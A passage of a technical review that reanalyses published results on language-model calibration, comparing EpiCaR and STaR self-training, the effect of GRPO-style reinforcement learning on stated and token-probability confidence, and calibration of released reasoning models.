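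### Why the loss rewards honest confidence

The verdict loss is the logarithmic score of the probability $c$ that the model gives to "yes", so it is a proper scoring rule. Suppose that a share $p$ of the solutions the model cannot tell apart are correct. The expected loss on them, and its derivative, are

$$L(c)=-p\log c-(1-p)\log(1-c),\qquad L'(c)=\frac{c-p}{c(1-c)}$$

The derivative is negative below $p$ and positive above it, so the loss is lowest at $c=p$. For $p=0.7$, the average loss is 0.61 at a confidence of 0.7 and 0.93 at a confidence of 0.95. A model that minimised this loss would be calibrated on solutions like those in its training set.

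A calibrated judge may not be able to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. A judge that recognises only the topic of a problem can do no better than report the success rate for that topic, which is calibrated but not very informative. A judge that detected every mistake would report 0 or 1 each time, which is also calibrated and has an AUROC of 1.

The optimum is also calibrated to solutions written by the previous round's model, while the test measures the new model's confidence in its own solutions. Suppose the old model solved 40% of some type of problem, the new one solves 50%, and the judge can't tell right solutions from wrong ones. The judge will then report 0.4 and be underconfident by 0.1. It could instead be overconfident if training made the remaining mistakes more convincing.

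A second mismatch is that the training solutions are sampled, while the main test uses greedy decoding, which tends to produce better solutions. The original Qwen-3-1.7B solved 41.4% of the MATH test problems with greedy decoding, but only 29.6% of a 500-problem subset when it sampled a single solution. A judge that learned its success rate from samples would underestimate the chance that a greedy answer is correct.

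### Keeping format errors out of the labels

MATH solutions put the final answer in a box so that a program can find it. If a model reasons correctly but omits the box, the checker marks the solution wrong. STaR then only loses a good example, while EpiCaR gives the valid reasoning a "no" label.

To prevent this, Yeom and colleagues use a procedure they call adaptive injection decoding, which intervenes while the model is writing. If the model is about to stop without a boxed answer, or comes within about 150 tokens of the length limit, the decoder inserts "So, the answer is" and opens a box. It closes the box if the model then stops too early, and closes any box whose contents run past 40 tokens.

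Without it, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 14.47% to 2.56% and its AUROC from 0.594 to 0.507, while its ECE rose from 0.415 to 0.580. Qwen-3-8B lost less than two points of accuracy, and its ECE rose only from 0.133 to 0.152. The researchers attribute Llama's decline to the mislabelled verdicts. They may be right, but 2.56% is also far below the untrained model's 13.30%, and missing boxes at test time could explain part of the drop. The accuracy of the labels in this kind of training depends on the program that reads the answers.

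### Did STaR harm calibration?

According to Yeom and colleagues, STaR "consistently incurs a calibration cost". Their own results on MATH are mixed:

| Model | Accuracy, original → STaR | ECE, original → STaR | AUROC, original → STaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.30% → 3.46% | 0.841 → 0.838 | 0.525 → 0.491 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.56% → 7.38% | 0.376 → 0.382 | 0.555 → 0.562 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.30% → 13.46% | 0.496 → 0.494 | 0.544 → 0.570 |
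| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.44% → 38.16% | 0.101 → 0.124 | 0.408 → 0.430 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.66% → 43.20% | 0.093 → 0.273 | 0.676 → 0.765 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.86% → 49.52% | 0.196 → 0.179 | 0.727 → 0.710 |

ECE rose in three models and fell in three, and only the rise in Qwen-3-4B is large. AUROC rose in four of the six. The researchers illustrate the harm with the fall in AUROC from 0.525 to 0.491 in Llama-3-1B, but that model got only about 170 of 5,000 problems right. With so few correct answers, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02, so a difference of 0.034 could easily be due to chance.

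The Llama results provide little evidence about whether training for accuracy worsens calibration, because the training changed accuracy by only eight or nine problems out of 5,000. The researchers trained only small add-on matrices (LoRA) and used a learning rate that is low for this method, which may be why accuracy changed so little. Llama-3-1B was already very overconfident before any self-training. Its ECE implies an average confidence of at least 0.8 on problems that it got wrong 97% of the time.

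STaR also never trains the yes/no answer, so it could make "yes" either more or less likely. In Qwen-3-4B it probably made "yes" more likely in general. This model's ECE rose on MATH but fell from 0.364 to 0.099 on GSM8K, a set of easier school arithmetic problems, so testing only on GSM8K would have suggested that STaR repairs calibration. The original model solved 85% of the GSM8K problems but was underconfident on them. A general rise in confidence would have corrected this and caused overconfidence on MATH.

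Sample agreement is a better place to look for the effect of narrowing, since training on solutions changes it directly. The researchers drew 30 solutions per problem on a 500-problem subset called MATH-500 and measured the agreement on the most common answer. The two larger Qwen models show the pattern most clearly:

| Model | One sample, accuracy | Majority of 30, accuracy | ECE of sample agreement |
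|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B, original | 36.6% | 54.6% | 0.057 |
| Qwen-3-4B, STaR | 41.8% | 54.6% | 0.123 |
| Qwen-3-4B, EpiCaR | 44.4% | 53.8% | 0.111 |
| Qwen-3-8B, original | 40.8% | 58.0% | 0.077 |
| Qwen-3-8B, STaR | 47.8% | 57.8% | 0.101 |
| Qwen-3-8B, EpiCaR | 46.0% | 59.2% | 0.096 |

STaR raised the accuracy of single samples by 5 and 7 points but did not improve the accuracy of the majority answer. One would expect this if training mostly moved probability to answers that were already the most common, which makes a model overconfident. With 500 problems, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of a few hundredths, so only the rise in the 4-billion-parameter model is clear.

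In Qwen-3-1.7B, STaR also raised the accuracy of the majority answer, from 39.6% to 48.8%, while the ECE of sample agreement stayed at about 0.118. That fits the same explanation, although this model's greedy accuracy on the full test set fell. I put more weight on these sample-agreement results than on the yes/no figures as evidence about STaR, though they come from very few models. EpiCaR hardly improves on STaR by this measure. It trains on the same kind of correct solutions, so it has no obvious way to prevent the narrowing.

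### What training the verdict changed

EpiCaR did have a large effect on stated confidence. Its MATH results are below. For comparison, the last column gives the Brier score, $p(1-p)$, that a forecaster would get by reporting the model's overall accuracy $p$ on every problem.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.30% | 0.871 | 0.573 | 0.800 | 0.032 |
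| Llama-3-3B | 8.58% | 0.108 | 0.568 | 0.097 | 0.078 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.42% | 0.415 | 0.595 | 0.298 | 0.123 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 42.34% | 0.297 | 0.637 | 0.323 | 0.244 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 43.50% | 0.137 | 0.835 | 0.193 | 0.246 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 49.76% | 0.131 | 0.797 | 0.206 | 0.250 |

EpiCaR has a higher AUROC than STaR in all six models. Its ECE is lower only in the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, where its accuracy and Brier score are also better, so the main claim of Yeom and colleagues holds on this test set. When EpiCaR is compared with the original models, the claim has one exception, Qwen-3-4B, whose ECE rose from 0.093 to 0.137.

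Llama-3-3B had the largest improvement in ECE, from 0.382 with STaR to 0.108, but its AUROC rose only from 0.562 to 0.568. Evidently, training lowered the model's confidence to reflect that most of its answers are wrong, but barely improved its ability to tell which ones. The lower confidence is useful, but as the last column shows, a user who knew the model's accuracy could have done better by ignoring its confidence and using that accuracy as a constant forecast for every answer. Only the two larger Qwen models beat the constant forecast.

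Llama-3-1B's high confidence is harder to explain. Around 97% of the verdicts in its training set should have been "no", yet after three rounds its average confidence was still at least 0.83. The researchers suggest that such a weak model produces too few correct solutions to learn what distinguishes them. This would explain poor ranking but not high confidence, because a model that always answered "no" would have been right about 97% of the time. Training must have stopped far from the optimum of the verdict loss.

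EpiCaR also raised accuracy over STaR in five of the six models, but the gain was less than a third of a percentage point in the two larger Qwen models, which is well within chance. In Llama-3-3B, accuracy was 7.38% with STaR and 8.58% with EpiCaR, a difference of 60 problems and about twice the standard error. Learning to recognise mistakes may help a model avoid them, or the gain may come from more training. At a success rate of 8%, 100 solutions give STaR 8 training examples and EpiCaR 108, so EpiCaR makes many more updates in the same number of passes over the data.

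A fairer comparison would take the final STaR model and train only its yes/no answer about whether a solution is correct, using its own graded solutions. The STaR models in this experiment had never been trained to answer that question, while the EpiCaR models had been trained on it for three rounds. Yeom and colleagues cite Kapoor and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning on a small set of graded answers gives much better confidence estimates than prompting alone. Much of EpiCaR's advantage could therefore come from training on the yes/no question, whether or not that training is part of the self-training loop.

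### How ranking can improve while ECE gets worse

EpiCaR's results were most mixed on Qwen-3-1.7B. Its AUROC was better than STaR's (0.637 versus 0.430), but its ECE was worse (0.297 versus 0.124).

These two changes are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If a model gets four of ten answers right and gives each right answer a confidence of 0.15 and each wrong one 0.05, every right answer ranks above every wrong one, so AUROC is 1. But its confidence is 0.85 too low on the right answers and 0.05 too high on the wrong ones, so ECE is $0.4\times0.85+0.6\times0.05=0.37$. A second model that gives the same ten answers a confidence of 0.4 each has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

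The first model is more useful to anyone who has some graded answers, because they could use them to discover that a confidence of 0.15 means "right" and 0.05 means "wrong". It is worse for a user who takes the numbers at face value. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, can adjust confidences after training without changing their order.

The original Qwen-3-1.7B was not well calibrated either, despite an ECE of 0.101. Its AUROC was 0.408, so it tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, a tendency that EpiCaR reversed.

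Yeom and colleagues suggest that ECE stays high because their objective doesn't explicitly train the probability of "yes" to match accuracy. But the log loss on the verdicts does train this, at least on the training distribution. More plausible causes are too little training on the verdicts and differences between training and test solutions. The lag of one round is probably a minor factor in Qwen-3-1.7B, whose greedy accuracy changed by less than a point over the procedure.

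### Easier arithmetic and short programs

The researchers tested the MATH-trained models on GSM8K without further training:

| Model | Accuracy, STaR → EpiCaR | ECE, STaR → EpiCaR | AUROC, STaR → EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.49% → 3.64% | 0.840 → 0.922 | 0.478 → 0.645 |
| Llama-3-3B | 17.13% → 21.46% | 0.284 → 0.020 | 0.497 → 0.606 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.15% → 37.45% | 0.338 → 0.223 | 0.561 → 0.565 |
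| Qwen-3-1.7B | 78.54% → 79.30% | 0.541 → 0.671 | 0.493 → 0.660 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 86.05% → 88.25% | 0.099 → 0.132 | 0.693 → 0.756 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 87.95% → 89.46% | 0.215 → 0.364 | 0.678 → 0.722 |

Accuracy and AUROC were higher under EpiCaR in every model, and the accuracy gains of 4 and 5 points in the larger Llama models are too large to be explained by the choice of test problems. But ECE was worse in four of the six models, including the largest Qwen model. The researchers acknowledge this gap between ranking and absolute calibration on unfamiliar problems.

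The Qwen-3-1.7B and 8B models fail by being underconfident. Qwen-3-1.7B is right 79% of the time, so it can't be overconfident by 0.67 on average, since confidence can't exceed 1. Its average confidence appears to be near 0.12. That of Qwen-3-8B appears to be between 0.53 and 0.74, against an accuracy of 89%. EpiCaR trained these models on problems they failed more than half the time. If their verdicts partly reflected that failure rate, they would be too doubtful on easier problems.

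The same reasoning casts some doubt on the best number in the table, the ECE of 0.020 for Llama-3-3B. The model's average confidence was about 0.2 on GSM8K and probably close to that on MATH, but it was right 21% of the time on GSM8K and only 9% of the time on MATH. It may have expressed about the same confidence everywhere, which happened to match its accuracy on GSM8K.

For programming, Yeom and colleagues tested the two 8-billion-parameter models on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. A solution counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the task. The accuracies match a test set of 257 tasks. If so, Llama-3-8B solved 97 tasks after STaR and 101 after EpiCaR, while Qwen-3-8B solved 116 and 118. STaR lowered AUROC from 0.551 to 0.523 for Llama and from 0.622 to 0.577 for Qwen. With EpiCaR, it was 0.538 for Llama and 0.628 for Qwen. This is the pattern expected if training on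 a model's own correct solutions worsens calibration and self-evaluation counters the effect, but with so few tasks each AUROC has a standard error of nearly 0.04.

Llama-3-8B's ECE on MBPP fell from 0.390 under STaR to 0.113 under EpiCaR, and its Brier score fell from 0.387 to 0.246. A model that reported 0.5 on every task would have scored almost the same as the EpiCaR model, with an ECE of 0.107 and a Brier score of 0.25. The preprint labels these ECE values as measured after temperature scaling, which can pull every confidence towards 0.5. That should have lowered the STaR model's ECE to about 0.12, so the reported 0.390 is puzzling. For Qwen-3-8B, the Brier score was 0.285 under both methods.

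### Confidence-weighted voting

A model's confidence can also help it choose among several attempts. In ordinary majority voting, each sampled solution counts once. Confidence-informed self-consistency, or CISC, a method by Taubenfeld and colleagues (2025), gives more confident solutions more weight. If solution $i$ reaches answer $a_i$ with confidence $c_i$, the method chooses

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{i:\,a_i=a}\frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/T}}$$

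The constant $T$ sets how much confidence matters. Suppose three samples answer 48, with confidences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and two answer 52, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7. A majority vote picks 48. With $T=1$, the weights add up to 0.47 for 48 and 0.53 for 52, so 52 wins. A very large $T$ makes the weights nearly equal and restores the majority vote, while a very small $T$ gives nearly all the weight to the most confident solution.

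The claim that 10 samples match 30 comes from applying this method to MATH-500. With 10 weighted samples, EpiCaR reached 58.0% accuracy for Qwen-3-8B and 21.8% for Llama-3-8B. STaR with a majority vote over 30 samples reached 57.8% and 21.6%, a difference of one problem out of 500 in each case. The claim also holds for the two smaller Qwen models, but not for Llama-3-3B, where EpiCaR reached 13.6% and STaR 15.0%, or for Llama-3-1B, where they reached 3.2% and 4.4%.

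STaR is a weak baseline here. Without any self-training, Llama-3-8B reached 23.6% with a majority vote over 30 samples, well above EpiCaR's result with 10. Qwen-3-8B without self-training reached 58.0% with 30 samples, and EpiCaR matched that with 10. For Qwen-3-8B, EpiCaR therefore needs fewer samples even when compared with the original model instead of STaR.

Most of the saving doesn't come from weighting the votes, though. With a plain majority vote over 10 samples, EpiCaR already reached 57.4% in Qwen-3-8B and 21.0% in Llama-3-8B, so weighting added three or four correct answers. With 30 samples, weighting improved EpiCaR's result in three models, lowered it in two and made no difference in one. The only sizeable gain was in Qwen-3-4B, from 53.8% to 57.2%.

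Yeom and colleagues also report that STaR's confidence becomes less informative with more samples, because its errors increasingly agree with one another. For Llama-3-8B, the AUROC of STaR's sample agreement fell from 0.790 with 5 samples to 0.739 with 30. They say EpiCaR's AUROC holds steady or improves. Under majority voting it fell only slightly, from 0.782 to 0.772, but under weighted voting it fell from 0.851 to 0.764, a larger drop than STaR's.

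The small benefit from weighting is consistent with EpiCaR's higher AUROC. AUROC compares right and wrong answers across the whole test set, so a model can score well by assigning high confidence to answers on easy problems and low confidence to answers on hard ones. Knowing which problems are hard doesn't help with voting, which compares solutions to a single problem. Weighting helps only if the model can tell right solutions from wrong ones to the same problem.

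## Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers

STaR changed the accuracy of most of Yeom and colleagues' models too little to reveal much about calibration. RLVR changes accuracy far more, and two teams have measured the same models before and after it. In each team's main experiment, the trained model was more confident, but its ECE fell on problems like those in training because accuracy rose more than confidence did. However, confidence often became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and ECE sometimes rose on unfamiliar tasks.

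One piece of arithmetic explains most of these results. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is simply its average confidence minus its accuracy, so

$$\Delta\mathrm{ECE}=\Delta\text{confidence}-\Delta\text{accuracy}$$

ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, and it is larger when some bins are underconfident and others are overconfident. Accuracy plus ECE is therefore an upper limit on average confidence, which is useful because papers often don't report average confidence.

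### GRPO on competition mathematics

Ma and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, a fully post-trained chat model, with its long "thinking" mode switched off. They ran GRPO for about 120 updates on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, sampling 8 solutions per problem with a limit of 3,000 tokens each. They tested the model on MATH-500, two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 hard problems a year, and two years of the easier American Mathematics Competitions (AMC).

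They measured confidence in two ways. One was sequence probability. For the other, they asked the model to write a number between 0 and 1 after its answer. These are the averages they give over the five tests:

| Confidence measure | Accuracy, before → after | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

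The accuracies differ between the rows because asking for a number changes the prompt, which lowered the model's accuracy by about three points both before and after training.

Two of the averages in the first row don't match the results for the individual tests. The five ECE values after training average 0.263, not 0.248, and the five AUROC values before training average 0.776, not 0.796. With these corrections, ECE and AUROC both still fall, but AUROC falls by only 0.027, a little over half the drop in the table's averages.

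Average stated confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, which was 0.90 before training and 0.95 after. It was probably close to these limits, since the model was overconfident almost everywhere. If so, accuracy rose by 11 points and confidence by about 5, and ECE fell by the difference. The model didn't become better at judging its answers. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell on all five tests, and on MATH-500 it went from 0.566 to 0.475, slightly worse than guessing. The AUROC of sequence probability fell on four of the five. Most of these changes are small for tests of this size, and each comes from a single training run, but the consistent fall for stated confidence is hard to attribute to chance.

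The team repeated the experiment with two other models and reported only accuracy and ECE. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose and its ECE fell on all five tests. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a weaker model from Meta, ECE fell on four of the five tests. On the fifth, AIME 2024, its accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 5.0% and its ECE rose from 0.710 to 0.731.

Llama's results also show that GRPO doesn't always raise confidence. Before training, Llama solved none of the AIME 2025 problems and had an ECE of 0.645, which equals its average confidence because its accuracy was zero. After training, it solved 4.4% of them with an ECE of 0.582, so its average confidence had fallen to at most 0.626.

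Programming gave a different result for ranking. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on programming tasks and tested it on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, and on HumanEval+, a set of short functions:

| Test | Accuracy, before → after | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 22.8% → 32.0% | 0.482 → 0.393 | 0.634 → 0.693 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 19.6% → 27.8% | 0.458 → 0.386 | 0.659 → 0.788 |
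| HumanEval+ | 90.2% → 94.4% | 0.077 → 0.083 | 0.802 → 0.821 |

AUROC rose on all three, so rewarding correctness does not necessarily cause the loss of ranking seen in mathematics. The experiment does not show why the two subjects differ.

### What the rise in sequence probability measures

Ma and colleagues also tracked Qwen3-8B's confidence on AIME 2024 during training. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. This is their most direct evidence that GRPO makes a model more confident.

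These numbers are hard to reconcile with the paper's formula, which multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. The trained model's responses average about 1,300 tokens, so a product of 0.98 would require a typical token probability of 0.99998, which is implausible for text sampled from a language model. The appendix describes this step only as "aggregating" the tokens' log-probabilities, so the team probably averaged them. In that case, 0.98 is the probability of a typical token, and the whole response has a probability of a few in a trillion.

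The rise from 0.88 to 0.98 is then the same loss of entropy that Cui and colleagues measured in other models. The model may not have become surer of its answer, because a solution can use routine wording and still rest on a guess. But sequence probability ranked answers better than stated confidence did, both before and after training.

The rise in average confidence shows that wrong solutions also became more predictable. The trained model got 57.5% of its AIME 2024 answers wrong. Even if every correct answer had a confidence of 1, the wrong ones must average at least 0.965 for the overall average to reach 0.98. Before training, the overall average was 0.88, and the average for wrong answers was probably a little lower, since the AUROC of 0.75 means they tended to get lower confidence. A user who rejected answers with confidence below 0.95 would have caught many mistakes before training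 but few afterwards.

### A measure of overconfidence that exceeds its own limit

The variant of ECE that Ma and colleagues report for overconfidence is positive calibration error (PCE), which adds up only the bins where confidence is higher than accuracy:

$$\mathrm{PCE}=\sum_{m:\ \mathrm{conf}(B_m)>\mathrm{acc}(B_m)}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big(\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\big)$$

They report that GRPO raised PCE from 0.312 to 0.362 and conclude that RLVR makes overconfidence worse.

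PCE as defined can't be larger than ECE. It adds up some of the terms in ECE and leaves out the rest, and no term is negative. Yet for sequence probability after GRPO, the printed PCE is larger than the printed ECE on all five tests:

| Test | ECE after GRPO | PCE after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.054 | 0.104 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.370 | 0.505 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.469 | 0.556 |
| AMC 2023 | 0.160 | 0.277 |
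| AMC 2024 | 0.264 | 0.370 |

The same thing happens on two of the five tests before training, and in the programming results. The appendix gives no other definition. One possible explanation is that the team's program divides by the number of answers in the overconfident bins instead of by all $N$ answers. PCE would then be the average excess among overconfident answers, and it could rise while overconfidence became rarer. Suppose every answer is overconfident by 0.3 before training, and afterwards half are overconfident by 0.4 and the rest are perfectly calibrated. PCE falls from 0.3 to 0.2 under the printed formula, but rises from 0.3 to 0.4 if the program divides by only the overconfident answers.

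The text also presents 0.312 and 0.362 as results for AIME 2024, but in the table they are averages over all five tests, and the AIME 2024 values are 0.431 and 0.505. The confidence curve doesn't fit the table either. With an average confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 42.5%, both ECE and PCE would have to be at least 0.555, but in the table they are 0.370 and 0.505. The curve and the table must come from different confidence values or different evaluations.

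The reported rise in PCE therefore supports only the weak claim that some measure of excess confidence, computed from token probabilities in a way the paper doesn't fully describe, went up on all five tests. The size of the increase has no clear meaning. For stated confidence, where the values after training stay within the limit, PCE fell from 0.426 to 0.363. Overconfidence, measured as average confidence minus accuracy, also fell on AIME 2024, from about 0.605 to 0.555 if the curve is accurate.

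The trained model is still a poor judge of its own work. It gives wrong answers with very high confidence, and in mathematics its confidence ranks answers less well. But the claim that GRPO increased its overconfidence overall depends on PCE, which isn't reliable enough to support that claim.

### Training on one task and testing on others

Damani and colleagues ran the clearest test of how the effects carry over to unfamiliar tasks. They separately trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had no chat training, on two kinds of problem. They used GRPO with 32 responses per question, no KL penalty and no division by the standard deviation.

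The first training set had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions had both relevant paragraphs, a third had one, and a third had neither, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The second set had 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, limited to those that a small Llama model solved at most 70% of the time.

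At test time they measured stated confidence. The results before and after RLVR were:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 1.00 |
| HotpotQA | Six other tasks | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 1.00 |
| Mathematics | Three mathematics tests | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.47 | 0.95 → 0.99 |
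| Mathematics | Five other tasks | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.52 | 0.93 → 1.02 |

The model's confidence rose from around 0.93 to nearly 1 in both of the first two rows, but the results differ because accuracy changed by different amounts. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by 23 points, so the gap shrank by 0.16. On the other tasks, accuracy rose by less than one point, so nearly all of the extra confidence became extra error.

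After training on HotpotQA, the model gave almost every answer a confidence between 0.9 and 1. Its ECE and Brier score both match its error rate (37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the other tasks), as happens when confidence is always 1. The nearly constant confidence also explains the AUROC of 0.50.

The mathematics model follows the same pattern on mathematics. On other tasks, its accuracy rose by almost 5 points, but its ECE still rose by 0.04, partly because its confidence again moved close to 1. The sum of 1.02 in the last column points to another cause, because accuracy plus ECE can exceed 1 only if confidence is below accuracy in some bins. The model may really have been underconfident on those answers, or the program that extracts the confidence may have misread a few numbers.

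The averages conceal large differences between tasks. These are the six tasks that the HotpotQA model had not trained on:

| Task | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 13.5% → 12.4% | 0.81 → 0.88 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 57.8% → 62.2% | 0.37 → 0.38 |
| CommonsenseQA | 88.6% → 90.8% | 0.00 → 0.09 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 39.5% → 39.5% | 0.51 → 0.60 |
| MATH-500 | 46.8% → 38.6% | 0.49 → 0.61 |
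| GSM8K | 73.5% → 80.1% | 0.22 → 0.20 |

ECE fell only on GSM8K, which also had the largest gain in accuracy. On MATH-500, the training made the model less accurate and more confident. The original model had a perfect ECE on CommonsenseQA by coincidence. It was about 90% confident on most tasks, including those where it was usually wrong, and CommonsenseQA is the one task where it was right about 90% of the time.

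The original model's confidence also barely distinguished its correct answers from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.54, where 0.5 is chance), and RLVR removed what little variation there was in its confidence. When asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, the original model gave a wrong name with a confidence of 0.95, and the trained model gave a different wrong name with a confidence of 100 out of 100.

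This overconfidence matters most when the evidence is missing. The HotpotQA test in the table above always includes both relevant paragraphs, but Damani and colleagues also tested the model on 500 questions with paragraphs removed, as in training. On these questions, accuracy rose from 30.4% to 46.0% and ECE fell from 0.59 to 0.54, but AUROC fell from 0.59 to 0.50. The model still reported full confidence when it had to guess, even though it had been trained on thousands of questions with missing evidence.

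### How much depends on the question

The evaluators asked the two models in this comparison for their confidence in different ways. They prompted the original model to analyse its confidence and then state it. The trained model's prompt didn't mention confidence, but after the model answered, the evaluators appended a sentence that began "Thinking time ended" and asked for a number from 0 to 100. This difference could account for part of the rise from 0.93 to 1.

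Damani and colleagues also ran the HotpotQA model with a longer prompt that asked it to list possible weaknesses in its solution before stating its confidence. On the six other tasks, its accuracy was 52.6% and its ECE was 0.39, no worse than the original model's 0.40. Its Brier score was 0.41, the same as the original model's. On HotpotQA, the longer prompt lowered ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

So the loss of calibration on unfamiliar tasks disappears when the trained model has to reflect first. This comparison isn't perfectly fair either, because the longer prompt encourages doubt more than the original model's prompt did. A fair test would give both models both prompts. The trained model is still very poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.39, but the result weakens the claim that RLVR itself caused the increase from 0.40 to 0.46.

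The trained model's outputs also contained some information about its mistakes that its stated confidence didn't reflect. On HotpotQA, the average probability of the tokens in its final answer had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.50 for its stated confidence. On mathematics, the AUROC for average token probability was only 0.52. Classifiers trained on the model's outputs recovered more of this information.

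Repeating the experiment with other models gave weaker effects. Damani and colleagues trained two more on HotpotQA:

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other tasks, accuracy | Other tasks, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 16.4% → 61.7% | 0.79 → 0.38 | 47.8% → 50.8% | 0.48 → 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.1% → 62.7% | 0.34 → 0.36 | 62.8% → 65.5% | 0.28 → 0.29 |

Neither OLMo nor Qwen3-8B shows a clear rise in ECE on unfamiliar tasks. OLMo improved hugely on HotpotQA, mainly because it started at 16%. Qwen3-8B learned almost nothing new from the training, so there was no rise in accuracy to lower its ECE. Its AUROC on the other tasks rose slightly, from 0.59 to 0.62. The abstract's statement that "ordinary RL hurts calibration" therefore describes the original Qwen2.5 experiment better than these two.

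### Comparisons of released reasoning models

Other studies test whether companies' released models are better calibrated if they were trained to reason. The results appear to conflict. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon and colleagues, 2025) finds that they are, and Damani and colleagues summarise its explanation as introspection and slow thinking. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) finds clearly better calibration on reasoning tasks but mixed results on factual ones. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) emphasises overconfidence that can grow as a model reasons for longer.

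Zeng and colleagues compared the stated confidence of three groups of models. The first group was ordinary chat models, including DeepSeek-V3 and the Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The second was distilled models, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen models of the same two sizes on 800,000 examples written by a version of DeepSeek-R1. The third was models trained to reason with reinforcement learning, including DeepSeek-R1.

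DeepSeek-V3 and R1 differ greatly on reasoning tasks. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, V3 was right 23% of the time with an ECE of 0.570, and R1 was right 68% of the time with an ECE of 0.136. Most of the improvement in ECE comes from higher accuracy, but AUROC also rose, from 0.798 to 0.942. On difficult science questions from GPQA, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 68.7%, and ECE fell from 0.354 to 0.082, which is more than the gain in accuracy can explain. R1's average confidence on these questions was at most 0.77, while V3's was probably about 0.84.

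Two pairs come closer to a before-and-after test, because other groups took the distilled models and added reinforcement learning. DeepCoder-14B continues from the 14-billion-parameter model with training on programming, and Skywork-OR1-32B continues from the larger one with training on mathematics:

| Task | 14B accuracy | 14B ECE | 32B accuracy | 32B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 46.7% → 57.7% | 0.342 → 0.222 | 65.7% → 51.3% | 0.240 → 0.183 |
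| GPQA | 54.0% → 56.1% | 0.244 → 0.225 | 62.6% → 63.6% | 0.217 → 0.174 |
| SuperGPQA (many subjects) | 40.7% → 41.4% | 0.386 → 0.378 | 48.1% → 50.4% | 0.352 → 0.298 |
| LiveBench (logic puzzles) | 58.7% → 62.7% | 0.265 → 0.222 | 73.3% → 84.7% | 0.152 → 0.074 |
| SimpleQA | 5.7% → 5.3% | 0.719 → 0.705 | 7.3% → 6.8% | 0.702 → 0.624 |
| FreshQA (current facts) | 32.2% → 32.7% | 0.523 → 0.514 | 36.3% → 36.2% | 0.483 → 0.442 |

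ECE fell in all twelve cases, and AUROC rose in nine. This is the strongest evidence against the view that rewarding correct answers always makes a model's stated confidence worse. In several cases accuracy barely changed or fell, so the stated confidence must have fallen too. The oddest result is Skywork's on AIME, where ECE improved even though accuracy dropped by 14 points and the model had trained on mathematics. Its average confidence must have fallen by around 20 points, from about 0.90 to at most 0.70.

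The advantage depends on the prompt, as it did in the experiments of Damani and colleagues. The figures above come from a prompt that asks for the answer and the confidence together. When Zeng and colleagues asked the model to assess its answer in a second turn, DeepCoder had a higher ECE than the distilled model on all four reasoning tasks, including 0.244 against 0.223 on AIME. Skywork kept its advantage on three of the four. The paper's claim that reinforcement learning gives the best calibration under every prompt is therefore too strong for DeepCoder, the smaller model.

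On factual questions, the smaller reasoning models were worse calibrated than ordinary chat models. On SimpleQA, ECE was 0.625 for the chat model Qwen2.5-14B and 0.705 for the reasoning model DeepCoder. Chat models also declined to answer much more often, and Zeng and colleagues count only attempted questions in measuring calibration. Across the two factual tests, Qwen2.5-32B declined 2,492 questions, the distilled model 76 and Skywork 63. Reinforcement learning made little difference to this number, so the distilled models already rarely said "I don't know" before it was applied.

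Comparing models only on questions that all models of the same size attempted removes some of this selection. Among the 32-billion-parameter models, the chat model then had an ECE of 0.591, the distilled model 0.640 and Skywork 0.600, all with accuracy near 17%. DeepSeek-R1 still had a lower ECE than V3, at 0.317 compared with 0.496. Its accuracy was only seven percentage points higher, so it must also have been less confident.

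### Longer reasoning and confident mistakes

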